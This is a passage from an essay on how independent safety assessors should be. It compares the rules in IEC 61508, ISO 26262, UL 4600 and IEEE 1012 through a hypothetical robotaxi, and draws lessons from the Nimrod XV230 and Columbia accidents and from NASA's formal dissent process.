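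### An independent organisation inside the same company

An "independent organisation" can be part of the same company. A note in the 1997 draft allows a company to use its own staff if they belong to an internal organisation that has the right skills and is separate from the main developers in management and other resources. Omron's *Is There Any Correlation Between The Level Of Independence Required* reproduces a 2005 text in which IEC gave the same answer to people who asked whether they needed outside certification.

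The Health and Safety Department of Britain's old electricity board seems to be the kind of body the note describes. Such a department can build knowledge of a design over many years, and the project manager can't cut its staff. But it has the same chief executive as the developers. If the company pays partly in shares, the department's staff may also lose money if they delay a launch.

The same note makes the rule harder for small companies to meet. A start-up with twelve engineers and one manager has no independent department, and may have no one who is both competent and uninvolved. It may have to hire an outsider even at SIL 1, while a large manufacturer can keep a SIL 4 assessment in-house. This difference makes sense if independence means separation from the work, but less so if the main worry is pressure from senior management, since a large manufacturer's chief executive may want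 the launch as much as a start-up's manager does.

In practice, outside firms often do the assessment. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, a Norwegian university text, describes a typical assessment in which one or two people prepare for a few days and visit for one or two days. They check a sample of the main documents and interview the staff.

Clause 8 also affects how freely an assessor can work. In the 1997 draft, assessors must have access to everyone involved and to all relevant information and equipment. But the people in charge of safety on the project must approve the assessment plan, which covers the scope, the resources and the assessor's level of independence. Requiring their approval prevents misunderstandings but also lets the project argue for a narrower assessment before the assessment starts.

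The 61508 Association wants assessment to be a constructive, shared effort. If a team becomes defensive, it suggests in its guidance, the assessor may need to be "less critical, and more understanding and helpful". That could be good advice about tone, since people who feel attacked are less likely to volunteer their doubts. But a team could also use it to make an assessor feel rude for asking difficult questions, and even complete organisational separation would not prevent this.

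### The levels for road vehicles

ISO 26262, the car industry's standard, has four levels of independence, I0 to I3. They apply to confirmation measures, which are reviews of important work products, audits of the process, and the functional safety assessment. As Koopman summarises them, I0 and I1 require someone other than the person who made the work product, I2 requires someone from outside the team, and I3 requires someone from outside the department.

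The same reviewer could satisfy I0 and I1, but the check is only recommended at I0 and is compulsory at I1. At I2 the reviewer must not report to the same direct superior as the authors. At I3 the reviewer must be independent of the authors' department in management, resources and authority to release the product, so the manager who can approve the launch can't also be the reviewer's manager.

The level of independence required depends on the hazard. Engineers grade each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the dangerous situation arises, and how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm. These grades give the hazard an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest. In the 2018 edition, the independence required for a functional safety assessment rises with the ASIL as follows.

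| Hazard grade | Is the assessment compulsory? | Who may do it |
|---|---|---|
| ASIL A | No | No rule |
| ASIL B | No, but recommended (I0) | A different person |
| ASIL C | Yes (I2) | Someone with a different direct superior |
| ASIL D | Yes (I3) | Someone independent of the authors' department |

A robotaxi's failure to brake for pedestrians would probably be rated ASIL D, because it could kill someone, a city taxi meets pedestrians all day, and there is no driver to step in. The assessor would therefore need I3 independence, but could still be an employee of the robotaxi company, since no level in ISO 26262 requires an outside firm.

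Reviews of particular documents have their own required levels of independence. The review of the hazard analysis needs I3 at every grade, even when the team has rated the hazard as minor. This exception is sensible because a team that wrongly graded a dangerous fault as ASIL A would otherwise also avoid the independent review most likely to catch the mistake.

### What UL 4600 asks about the assessor

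UL 4600, the standard for self-driving vehicles, sets more requirements for the individual assessor. According to Koopman, assessors must disclose their conflicts of interest and the basis for their claimed competence, and for life-critical systems an outside body must accredit their independence. They must not have helped develop the system, and their management chain must be sufficiently independent of the design team's.

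Yet the assessor need not come from outside the company, as *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* (2021), by a principal contributor to the standard, states. Koopman's more recent description is consistent with this, because an employee may judge the robotaxi's safety case as long as an outside organisation, itself accredited to evaluate assessors, confirms that the employee is independent.

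Disclosure under UL 4600 could catch problems that ISO 26262 would miss. An assessor who works in another department and holds valuable stock options in the company could meet I3. Under UL 4600, the assessor would have to disclose the options, and the accreditor could decide that they were too large. How well this works depends on the accreditor, which can judge only the interests it knows about.

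The FAQ weakens the independent part of the work by assigning the substantive technical assessment of the safety case to experts within the development team. The independent assessor mainly audits whether the case is complete and traceable, meaning that a reader can follow each claim back to its evidence. An assessor could confirm that every claim about braking has a linked test report without deciding whether five hundred tests are enough. Froome's objection to auditing alone applies here too, since a complete and well-organised argument can still be wrong. On the other hand, the team's experts know the system best, and an auditor checking for completeness ought to notice a missing hazard or a claim without evidence.

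### Independence in three parts

IEEE 1012, a standard for verification and validation from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, doesn't treat independence as a single scale. Like the National Research Council committee that examined the space shuttle's software, it divides independence into three parts:

- **Technical independence** means that the checkers took no part in development and form their own understanding of the problem and the proposed solution. They use their own tools where possible and test any that they share with the developers.
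- **Managerial independence** means that a separate organisation is responsible for the checking. The checkers choose what to examine and how, and can report what they find without the developers' permission.
- **Financial independence** means that an organisation other than the developer controls the checkers' budget, so the developer can't stop an awkward investigation by cutting off the money.

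The standard describes several combinations of the three parts of independence. The "classical" arrangement, which it associates with the most critical systems, includes all three. In other arrangements, the checkers may report to the main contractor, work closely with the developers to give quick feedback, or be the developer's own employees.

Looking at the three parts separately shows gaps that a single scale misses. An outside firm whose budget comes from the robotaxi company's head of engineering would count as an independent organisation under IEC 61508 but would have no financial independence. IEEE 1012 covers verification and validation, which are narrower than a safety assessment, but the same questions apply equally well to an assessor.

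### Which pressures each level removes

The table compares five positions an assessor could hold. It assumes that employees own shares in the company, that an outside firm's staff do not, and that the firm did not help write the safety case.

| Pressure | Different person (I0, I1) | Different superior (I2) | Different department (I3) | Separate organisation in the same company | Outside firm the company hires |
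|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship | Removed | Removed | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| Shared assumptions | Left | Mostly left | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced further |
| Direct superior | Left | Removed | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| Common top management | Left | Left | Left | Left | Removed |
| Company shares | Left | Left | Left | Left | Removed |
| Repeat business | None | None | None | None | Added |

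Even at the lowest level of independence, assessors don't assess their own work. The next levels mostly change who the assessor reports to. Moving the assessment outside the company removes more pressures than any other step, but it adds the pressure to win the next contract. Under IEC 61508, both a separate internal organisation and an outside firm can qualify as an "independent organisation", although they still face very different pressures.

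No level of independence fully removes shared assumptions. An outside assessor may have studied at the same university as the developers, or spent ten years at a competitor that also assumed nobody crawls across a main road. Technical independence in IEEE 1012 addresses this more directly, because the checkers have to work out the problem for themselves.

Suppose the robotaxi company has three candidates to assess its braking. The first is an engineer from its battery department who has never worked on the braking and reports to the chief executive through different managers. If that department is separate enough in management, resources and release authority, the engineer meets I3 and could do the assessment at ASIL D. IEC 61508 would require more independence than a separate department provides for a SIL 3 function this novel. The engineer also shares a chief executive with the developers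 and has the same stock options. The company could remove one of these pressures by paying its assessors in cash instead of options.

The second candidate, an outside firm, qualifies at every SIL, and the chief executive can't fire its staff. But the firm still wants the company's repeat business. If it had helped write the safety case, it would break UL 4600's rule against taking part in development.

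The third is a government inspector, whom the company neither chose nor pays. IEC 61508 would put the inspector at the same level as the firm, because the standard's levels don't depend on who chooses the assessor. The inspector doesn't need repeat business, but their managers may want the launch to go ahead, as some FAA staff found with Boeing. The inspector may also know too little about machine learning.

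If pressure were the only concern, the inspector would be the best choice, but the company might learn more from the battery engineer. The company could have the engineer look for faults that take inside knowledge to find, and have the inspector decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

### Whether graded levels are good enough

Koopman considers the ISO 26262 levels a start, but thinks they rely on assumptions about how traditional car companies work. One is that the company will assign a competent reviewer. He argues that competence has to be judged across the whole assessment team, whose members together need to cover every relevant subject.

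IEC 61508 partly addresses this criticism. The 1997 draft requires assessors to be competent for the work and calls for stricter checks of competence when the design is new or the SIL is high, and the third edition adds more detail. The 61508 Association says competence matters because the most serious problems tend to be in areas that nobody has addressed, and people who work outside their experience often don't realise what they don't know. But the project still has a say in who does the assessment, so a company that wants an easy approval can look for someone whose qualifications are good enough on paper.

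Koopman's other main objection is that the levels assume healthy top management. An assessor from another department can take a serious concern to a chief executive who would delay a launch for safety, but I3 gives much less protection if the chief executive is determined to launch on time. Koopman adds that the assumptions are especially doubtful at a self-driving company that isn't trying to follow ISO 26262. His argument seems right, but it doesn't show how often I3 assessors give in to pressure, or whether outside firms do better.

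The best argument for graded levels is that independent assessment costs money, so it should be used where it does the most good. Suppose two assessors from an outside firm each spend five days on an assessment, in line with Lundteigen's description, and charge $1,500 a day, for a total of $15,000. If their assessment makes a dangerous fault one percentage point less likely to survive than a colleague's free check would, it pays for itself when the fault would do more than $1.5 million of harm. The expected benefit is only $500 for a machine that might cause a $50,000 injury, but $1 million for a braking fault that could do $100 million of harm across a fleet of robotaxis.

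Good assessors are also scarce. If every warning light needed an outside specialist, the few people who understand pedestrian detection would have less time to assess systems that can kill. With a lighter rule for minor hazards, companies may also get a second opinion where they would otherwise get none.

The calculation supports having a colleague check minor hazards, but it gives little reason to avoid an outside assessment of a robotaxi, since $15,000 is a tiny part of its development cost. A thorough assessment of software that learns from examples would take far longer than a week and cost much more, though the possible harm is also much larger. Clause 8 gives no figures on how many more faults an independent department finds than an independent person, so the boundaries between levels depend on the judgment of the committees that wrote them.

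Matching the assessor's independence to the safety integrity level also depends on getting that level right. If the robotaxi company wrongly classes its braking as SIL 2 instead of SIL 3, it accepts a failure rate up to ten times higher and also allows itself a less independent assessor. ISO 26262 requires an I3 review of every hazard analysis, which is the most direct protection against this mistake. A company could afford to have an outsider do that one review even if its own staff did the rest.

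## What independence costs in knowledge and access

The further assessors are from the makers, the less pressure they face, but they usually know less too. An engineer in the robotaxi company's battery department can walk over to the braking team and ask why a limit is 0.4 seconds. A government inspector has to request the answer in writing, and may not know the limit exists. An outsider who knows too little may miss a fault, or notice it but let a confident specialist explain it away.

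The second danger is the greater one for the review board in Koopman's example, which is strong in operations but weak in machine learning. Suppose the specialists tell the board that their detector found 99.9% of the pedestrians in 50,000 test images. A reviewer who knew the field would ask whether the test images came from the same streets and weeks as the training images, because a detector can pass such a test and still do badly in a new city. The board is free to ask this but doesn't know that it should. Koopman invites readers to look up who sits on the review boards of robotaxi companies. Not every member needs to know about machine learning, software safety and road vehicles, but he would be alarmed if a board had no members who knew about any one of these fields.

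### Why knowledgeable outsiders are scarce

Many of the outsiders who know most about a product work for its maker's competitors. Froome thinks a company may reasonably refuse an assessor from a rival, even one who signs a confidentiality agreement, because assessors can't forget what they have learned and may accidentally reveal it. He accepts that this makes it harder to find an assessor with experience in the field. Suppose 200 people in a country understand pedestrian detection well enough to judge it. If 60 work for the robotaxi company being assessed and 120 for its rivals, only 20 are left, and some of those may own shares in the company or have advised it.

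Rules that protect good assessors can also make bad ones hard to remove. Froome describes projects that hesitate to dismiss an ineffective assessor for fear of being accused of interfering. He suggests monitoring how much of the safety argument the assessor has covered. If the robotaxi's safety case makes 40 claims and the assessor has examined six, the company can complain about the limited coverage without discussing the verdict.

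### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. The crew couldn't reach the fire, and that part of the aircraft had no automatic system to put it out. The aircraft exploded within minutes, killing all 14 people on board. The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who specialised in aviation, to investigate, and he concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had probably overflowed during refuelling and caught fire on a hot-air duct.

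The danger in the Nimrod had been there for decades. The makers installed the original duct in about 1969, extended the hot-air system in about 1979 and added permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. The aircraft had a safety case, which should have found the danger. According to *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books, the safety case took from April 2001 to March 2005 to produce and cost more than £400,000.

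BAE Systems, the successor to the companies that had designed and modified the Nimrod, carried out the first two phases of the aircraft's safety case. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team, which looked after the aircraft in service, carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

#### How the sign-off came about

Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reprints the review's executive summary, which describes the sign-off. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", often with only a vague recommendation for further work. The fire hazard from the duct (H73) was both. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not disclose how much remained.

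QinetiQ sent someone poorly briefed to the critical meeting, and its representatives asked no intelligent questions. It then broke the relevant regulations and standards by signing off the work without having read any of BAE Systems' reports. The project team also signed off without reading the reports carefully, then rated the outstanding risks itself and classed H73 as "Tolerable". In November 2004, a few months before the safety case was complete, a hot-air duct had burst on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a wake-up call.

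#### What kind of failure it was

The failures Haddon-Cave found can be sorted roughly as follows, though some of them could go in more than one column.

| Organisation | Independence | Competence | Diligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE Systems | Analysed a design inherited from its own predecessors | Made many errors of fact, analysis and risk rating | Rushed the work and left hazards open |
| Project team | Rated the risks of an aircraft it managed, and did not properly appoint a safety adviser to audit the case | Gave the task to a fairly junior person with too little supervision, and involved too few people who operated the aircraft | Did not read the reports carefully |
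| QinetiQ | Never clarified its role, and was too compliant | Sent a poorly briefed person to the critical meeting | Read none of the reports before signing |

BAE Systems also failed to be honest when it kept quiet about the open hazards. This made the adviser's job harder, but the adviser would probably have found the problem by reading the reports, because noticing that 40% of the hazards were still open takes little knowledge of hot-air ducts.

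QinetiQ was a separate company and had not written the safety case, so it looked independent on an organisation chart. The executive summary mentions no threat or inducement to sign. A more independent or more expert adviser who read nothing would have done no better. Nimrod is therefore strong evidence that separation alone is not enough, but it is little help in judging how much technical knowledge an outsider needs.

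BAE Systems was an insider, well placed to know the Nimrod's design, yet it did not assess the worst hazard properly. Haddon-Cave found that the people involved widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. QinetiQ made the same assumption even though it was a separate company.

Management pressure may explain some of the carelessness. The ministry's logistics organisation was trying to cut its costs by 20% in five years, and *XV230 Chapter 13*, part of the full review, describes how safety received less attention as savings targets and reorganisations took priority. A project team short of time and specialists has good reason to hope that the contractor has done the work.

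BAE Systems responded that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. Most of the wreckage disappeared, and Haddon-Cave named three possible sources of the fuel, but he had no doubt that the duct ignited it. His criticism of the safety case doesn't depend on where the fuel came from.

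#### Bringing the writing closer and the checking further away

Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes Haddon-Cave's complaint that the ministry routinely paid for safety cases by consultants who "may never even have visited or examined the platform type in question". He recommended that the ministry write its safety cases in-house, with front-line staff playing a large part. But in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, Haddon-Cave (2013) also called for thorough independence in setting safety policy, regulating, auditing and enforcing.

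This division makes sense because whoever writes a hazard analysis needs to know how mechanics really refuel the aircraft, while whoever judges it needs to be free to reject it. Haddon-Cave also warned organisations that buy in work not to "outsource your thinking". They should remain an "intelligent customer" that knows enough to judge what it has bought. In *Nimrod Review*, a statement issued in December 2009, he welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new independent airworthiness authority (Haddon-Cave, 2009).

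### Whether independence is overrated

In October 2020, some British assessors held a webinar on whether their profession values independence too highly, IET's *Is Independence an Overrated Virtue?* (2020). The ISA Working Group's *ISA WG Webinar 1* answers audience questions in writing and describes the answers as personal opinions. One person, who had worked on a system for 20 years, worried that the only really competent people were "lost in the supply chain", working for the companies that supplied the parts, and asked how an assessor could use their competence without their conflicts of interest. The answer was that contracts with suppliers can provide for expert help and protect its independence, but that this involves trade-offs.

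The argument that independence is overrated starts from the loss of expertise. If everyone who understands a radar works for the company that makes it, a strict independence rule excludes them all and leaves the judgment to somebody who has to take their word for it. Independence is also easier to check than competence, because anyone can read an organisation chart but only an expert can judge another person's expertise. A company may therefore satisfy the rule on independence while neglecting the skill the rule was supposed to protect.

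The earlier example of the hazard analysis with 100 faults gives a rough idea of how much skill is worth giving up for independence. The author missed 30 faults, and a colleague with similar blind spots left about 20 of them. An outsider whose misses are unrelated to the author's does better than the colleague if the outsider misses less than 65% of faults. An outsider who misses 80% would leave 24 of the 30 and be the worse choice.

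This calculation assumes that reviewers report every fault they find. The radar maker's expert may recognise a fault and keep quiet about it, much as concerns about MCAS, the flight-control software on the 737 MAX, stayed inside Boeing. An assessor could instead treat the expert as a witness, asking detailed questions and checking the answers against test records, but would still need to know enough to ask good questions. In another answer, the ISA Working Group warns that terminology can hide problems, and calls this one of the strongest arguments for an assessment team with expertise in every technology the system uses.

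Specialists have gaps in their knowledge too. According to the same answers, some projects leave detailed software requirements to software specialists alone, who misinterpret them because they don't know how people will use the system. A robotaxi's assessors may therefore need someone who knows how taxis pick up passengers as well as someone who knows machine learning.

A company can also demand independence in the wrong place. A contributor to *Measurement + Control*, a 2013 discussion among safety engineers, knew of an organisation that had confused independent review with independent safety analysis. It was proud that its hazard analysts had nothing to do with the people who produced the system. The contributor thought the analysis therefore could not make the system safer. This is a single anecdote about an unnamed organisation, but the problem is plausible. If a braking team never talks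 to the people who analyse its hazards, it will hear about a bad design choice only after it has built the brakes.

### Early engagement and the growth of ownership

O'Connor, in *Safety and Mission Assurance*, describes the same problem at NASA, where he was the chief safety officer. As a test pilot, he had worked for two years with the designers of the American version of the Harrier, a fighter that can take off vertically, before the prototype first flew. He helped them design the throttle and stick so that the pilot would seldom have to let go of either. A change like this is easy to make while the controls are still a drawing. But people at NASA tended to think of the safety staff as "back-end folks" who came in late. New project rules were meant to give the safety staff an active role from the beginning.

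O'Connor accepts that this role is in tension with independence, since safety staff are supposed to challenge the designers' assumptions. He also wants them to go beyond "No, because" and help the project reach "Yes, if". He had seen people burn out from the stress of always being the naysayer. He gives good reasons for both early engagement and independence, but no rule for how much of one to give up for the other.

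An assessor who says "Yes, if the car stops for a crouching adult in heavy rain" leaves the engineers free to choose a solution. Adding "if you add a second radar" instead would be the kind of design advice that the ISA Working Group's code warns against, though under the code assessors may explain the consequences of a choice of technology. Froome adds that it isn't very helpful to call work unacceptable without saying why. Assessors shouldn't rewrite a weak passage themselves, but they can point its authors to published guidance or to similar projects.

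An assessor who never suggests a remedy can still come to feel that the project is partly theirs. After three years of design meetings, they will have absorbed many of the team's assumptions and made friends in the team. They will also have approved earlier versions of the work, so if they find a serious fault now, people might ask why they didn't find it before. They may come to overvalue the work, like the manager who thinks of the braking software as "my system".

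Closeness can therefore make an assessor more skilled and less useful at the same time. If the author misses 30% of faults, the assessor misses a share b, and the correlation between their misses is r, then the share that both miss is

0.3b + r√(0.21 × b(1 − b)).

Suppose an assessor joins the robotaxi project knowing little about it and stays for three years.

| Time on the project | Faults the assessor would miss alone (of 100) | Correlation with the author's misses | Faults that both miss |
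|---|---|---|---|
| First day | 60 | 0 | 18 |
| One year | 40 | 0.1 | about 14 |
| Three years | 30 | 0.5 | about 20 |

After three years, the assessor finds far more faults than on the first day, but slightly fewer that the author missed. The numbers are invented, so they aren't evidence that three years is too long, but they illustrate why a company can't judge a long-serving assessor by skill alone.

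### Ways to keep both knowledge and distance

Assessors and regulators have suggested several ways to get knowledge without giving up too much independence. These suggestions rest mostly on professional experience. The ISA Working Group checked the 2012 edition of its code against Haddon-Cave's findings, but neither it nor Froome reports how many more faults assessors find when they follow the advice. ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, doesn't prescribe a single arrangement for safety advice and independent challenge, but expects each operator to be able to show why its own is appropriate.

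**Mixed teams.** The ISA Working Group thinks one person is unlikely to be competent to assess all of a complex system, so it asks that the team collectively have the necessary skills and that one member take overall responsibility. A team can also combine different degrees of closeness. If the three-year veteran in the table works with a newcomer who misses 60% of faults, and their misses are unrelated, together they miss about 12 of the 100 faults, fewer than any single assessor in the table. But if the team has only one specialist in machine learning, the others may defer to that person, in effect leaving the pedestrian detector with one reviewer.

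Haddon-Cave's own inquiry is an encouraging example. He led a small team of military and civilian staff and had help from NASA, British Airways and others. According to the London Review of Books, the review was based in Ministry of Defence premises and some of its staff were on loan from the ministry, yet its conclusions left no doubt about its independence. Unlike many commercial assessors, however, Haddon-Cave did not need repeat business from the organisation he was assessing.

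Rotating assessors brings in fresh assumptions but discards what the old assessor had learned. In the table, a company that replaced its assessor after three years would go from about 20 missed faults to 18, and could expect 14 one year later. Replacing half the team at a time would keep some of the knowledge. Gujarat's three-year limit on auditors is a poor test of whether newcomers notice more, because much of the false reporting there was probably deliberate.

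**Early comments without design advice.** The ISA Working Group says that assessors can often give generic guidance early in a project without compromising their independence. The robotaxi's assessor could say in the first month what evidence a safety case for a pedestrian detector usually needs, so the company could collect it during testing. O'Connor's work on the Harrier shows how useful early comments can be, though his main job was to look after the pilot's workload, not to judge whether the finished aircraft was safe.

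Froome expects the developer to give the assessor whatever information an independent opinion requires, and the assessor to protect the developer's secrets in return. Outside evaluators of AI models have to make similar agreements. Access helps only if the assessor uses it, and QinetiQ had read none of BAE Systems' reports. An assessor's report could therefore list every document the assessor has read.

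Like UL 4600, the ISA Working Group calls for assessors to disclose their grounds for claiming competence. The group wants a written justification, for instance in the assessment plan. Britain has no general regulation of independent safety assessors, although the group notes that some industries, such as rail and aviation, run their own schemes. Froome reported in 2005 that the group had discussed formal third-party assessment of competence at length and had found difficulties with every scheme. The usual requirements were chartered engineer status and several years of relevant experience, which are weak evidence that someone understands a particular technology.

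A more useful disclosure would list the main claims in the safety case and name the team members competent to judge each one. The robotaxi company's list might have three names beside the brake hydraulics and none beside the pedestrian detector. The company could then look for a specialist before the assessment began.

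## What happens when the assessor says no

A company can ignore even an independent and competent assessor. Suppose the assessor of the robotaxi reports that it may not stop for a crawling child, and the head of engineering files the report and launches the cars anyway. The assessment has protected nobody, although a lawyer may use it after an accident. Koopman therefore asks whether a company treats a negative assessment as a veto or as a list of problems to fix before release, or whether its senior managers regularly ignore it. He also asks whether anyone writes down the assessor's opinion, since a company that fears trouble later may prefer to hear it in conversation.

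### What a negative finding can do

The effect of a negative finding depends on rules that the company, its customer or a regulator has set beforehand.

| Effect of the finding | What happens to the robotaxi | Who can let it go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | It stays off the road | Only the assessor |
| Action list | It stays off the road until the company has dealt with every item | Whoever decides that an item is closed |
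| Recorded disagreement | It stays off the road unless a named executive overrules the assessor in writing | The executive |
| Advice | It goes ahead if the project wants it to | The project manager |

An action list is almost a veto if the assessor decides when an item is closed, but closer to advice if the project decides. A recorded disagreement lets the company go ahead, but the executive who signs can't later claim not to have known about the crawling child. In the model of the decision to sign, this raises q, the executive's chance of having to answer for an accident.

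The American mining guidance by Sammarco and Fries allows acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection. The assessor's report should list the safety claims that lack support and the actions that would change the result to acceptance. It should also classify each gap as missing, insufficient or inappropriate evidence. If the robotaxi company never tested with a crawling dummy, its evidence is missing. Three such tests would probably be insufficient, and tests in a simulator that can't model crawling would be inappropriate. The equipment's provider is responsible for resolving every item, so the assessor doesn't become a designer. But the guidance has no legal force, so a rejection stops a machine only if someone with power over the mine or the manufacturer enforces it.

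British regulators often use a "letter of no objection". In the ISA Working Group's answers to its webinar audience, a member explains that the letter means the regulator has examined the safety case and is satisfied that all the issues are closed, but legal responsibility for safety stays with the duty holder. The member finds this reasonable in many ways, but thinks it can lead to weak regulation when there is strong pressure to get a system into service. A regulator under that pressure may find it easier not to object than to approve, because it can tell itself that it hasn't approved anything.

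Somebody also has to check that the actions happen. The same answers describe how a regulator usually tracks the recommendations of British public inquiries. The rail industry completed many of the recommendations from the Ladbroke Grove crash inquiries on time, but others proved unrealistic. An action list therefore needs a way to drop a bad item, preferably one that the project can't use on its own.

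### Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. About 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and made a hole in the left wing. Hot gas entered through the hole during re-entry and melted the wing from inside. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how NASA's engineers asked three times during the flight for pictures of the wing and never got them.

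#### The requests for pictures

The day after launch, a group reviewing film of it saw the strike, which was larger than any they had seen before. The group's chair asked for outside help photographing the wing. On the sixth day, a contractor's manager passed on a similar request from his engineers. Rodney Rocha, who co-chaired the team assessing the damage, also e-mailed his superiors in NASA's engineering directorate to ask whether they could "petition (beg)" another agency for pictures. The team chose this route partly because the managers running the mission had taken little part in its work. As a result, those managers saw the request as something the engineers wanted rather than something the flight needed.

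On the morning of 22 January, a NASA manager asked the military to start planning for the pictures, and NASA cancelled the request within 90 minutes. Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team in charge of the flight, had asked several colleagues whether anyone had a "requirement" for pictures. None did, but she hadn't asked the team analysing the strike. A United Space Alliance manager had meanwhile told that team that only a "mandatory need" would justify the pictures. When the board later asked team members what this meant, most of them shrugged. The engineers had to show that the damage was serious before they could get the pictures they needed to assess it, just as engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe on the night before Challenger's launch.

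Rocha wrote another e-mail calling the refusal wrong and "bordering on irresponsible". He mentioned the NASA posters that told staff to speak up if something wasn't safe. He printed the e-mail and showed it to a colleague but never sent it, because he did not want to jump the chain of command.

Two days later the team presented its analysis. It had used a computer model on a piece of debris about 400 times larger than those in the model's test data. The team stressed how uncertain the results were but said it had found no proof of danger. A manager cut the 40-minute presentation to a three-minute item at Ham's meeting, where, by the board's account, nobody asked a technical question.

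The engineers had said they couldn't tell, and the managers took this as a yes. An assessor in this position needs the power to demand more evidence. A veto over the launch would not have provided that power once Columbia was in orbit. But better evidence might not have saved the crew. Furniss, reporting before the board had finished its work, wrote that nobody knew whether the pictures would have changed the outcome.

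#### Why the safety staff were silent

The board found that NASA's safety staff were "present but passive" at the meetings. A safety manager at headquarters did call two colleagues about possibly asking the military for pictures. One replied that he had been told the strike was within past experience. The other, Bryan O'Connor, then NASA's most senior safety official, deferred to the shuttle's managers.

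The Columbia Accident Investigation Board blamed the silence largely on money and organisation. The shuttle programme bought safety services from NASA's centres, so it decided how much checking it would pay for. One official at the Johnson Space Center had four roles across the centre, the programme and headquarters, and was supposed to give an independent assessment of his own activities. The safety staff also lacked the means to do detailed analyses themselves, so they could either approve the engineers' work or argue against it in a committee where the other side almost always had more information.

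The Columbia accident board found that NASA's safety staff had less authority in practice than on paper. NASA told the board that any employee could stop an operation at the first hint of a problem, and its headquarters safety office signed a certificate of readiness as part of the launch process. After Challenger, the Rogers Commission had recommended a safety office with direct authority and independence from the programmes. NASA created the office but did not give its head direct authority, and much of the safety work still depended on the programmes for money. Congress's auditors complained about the funding in 1990, and NASA had still not centralised it in 2003.

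#### A technical authority

The board recommended that NASA set up an independent technical authority for the shuttle. The authority would write the technical requirements, decide what counted as an anomaly and verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. It alone could grant waivers, which are permissions to fly without meeting a requirement. The shuttle had 4,222 listed items whose failure could destroy the vehicle and kill the crew, and 3,233 of them (77%) had waivers. More than a third of those waivers had gone unreviewed for ten years.

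Such an authority could have acted before Columbia's final flight. The shuttle had a basic requirement that no debris should hit it. Foam had come off the same part of the tank two flights earlier, and NASA let the next shuttle fly with a justification that Ham, during Columbia's flight, called "lousy". Under the board's proposal, the programme would have needed a waiver from people who had nothing to lose from a delay. That would have removed the conflict of interest, which the manager of Challenger's boosters also had.

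The board supported its proposal with examples of organisations that already separated technical authority from the people responsible for the schedule. The US Navy had run its reactors for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Air Force launches, which the non-profit Aerospace Corporation independently verifies, had a failure rate of 2.9%, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. These figures show that organisations can operate under strict independent checks and still do their work. They are weaker evidence that the checks caused the lower failure rate, because the Air Force's rockets and budgets may have differed from the commercial ones.

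### How NASA handles dissent now

NASA changed its governance in 2005. Its project rules provide for a technical authority and protect dissenting opinions, and NASA (2013) traces both provisions to the Columbia board. NASA (2007) lists them among its main checks and balances, along with principles for waivers and independent reviews. The board had proposed a technical authority for the shuttle, but NASA wrote one into its rules for space flight projects in general.

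NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQ's* defined a dissent as a disagreement that someone thought important enough for higher management to review and decide, and specifically asked to have recorded. NASA renamed this "formal dissent" and updated the process in August 2020, according to the change log in NASA (2023). NASA (2024), a handbook for project managers, has separate sections on technical authority and formal dissent.

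Slides from NASA's chief engineer's office describe the steps. The two sides present their views together to the next level of management, and people at least two levels above the original decision must hear about the dispute. A dissenter who is unhappy with the process or the outcome can appeal further, up to the NASA Administrator. Rocha could have used this process without jumping the chain of command, because the appeal goes up the chain. Ham would have had to explain her decision beside him, which would probably have revealed that the request came from the team analysing the damage.

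But the dissenter has to come forward by name. Members of the damage team told the board they had kept quiet partly because they feared ridicule from their managers and peers. A rule against dismissing or demoting dissenters would not stop colleagues from ridiculing them. NASA had an anonymous reporting system at the time, but the board still found that dissenting views rarely reached the top. When a warning is anonymous, managers also can't easily ask the person who wrote it what it means.

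Goodin, a NASA safety engineer, suggests giving one person the job of devil's advocate, so that objections seem less personal because everyone knows that raising them is that person's role. Goodin also wants dissents kept on record, as courts keep judges' dissenting opinions. If the robotaxi company later expands to a city where children play in the street, its engineers could look up who had worried about crawling children, and why. The mining guidance calls for the assessor's report to give the version number of every document examined, which makes it harder to pretend that an approval covers a later design.

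Publication can give weight to advice that nobody has to follow. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress created after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967, can only advise NASA. *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO* (2026) reports that the panel was about to recommend that NASA re-examine its plans for Artemis IV, a mission to land astronauts on the Moon. NASA can still refuse, but it would have to do so publicly. Public advice can also be wrong. In 1996 the panel found that cost-cutting had not created unacceptable risks for the shuttle, but three years later another review warned that the desire to save money was eroding NASA's ability to manage risk.

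### Requiring a yes before release

Koopman argues that a company should not release a product until it has a positive independent assessment. Managers who want to launch on time are then under pressure to pass the assessment, which fits better with safety than pressure to meet a date alone. A head of engineering who used to see track tests as a delay now has a reason to start them early. Koopman accepts that any incentive can go wrong, but considers this one more productive than rewarding people for meeting a deadline.

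The argument works if making the car safer is the easiest way to pass. But the head of engineering could also pressure the assessor, who can now block the company's launch. Nobody has much reason to threaten an assessor who only gives advice.

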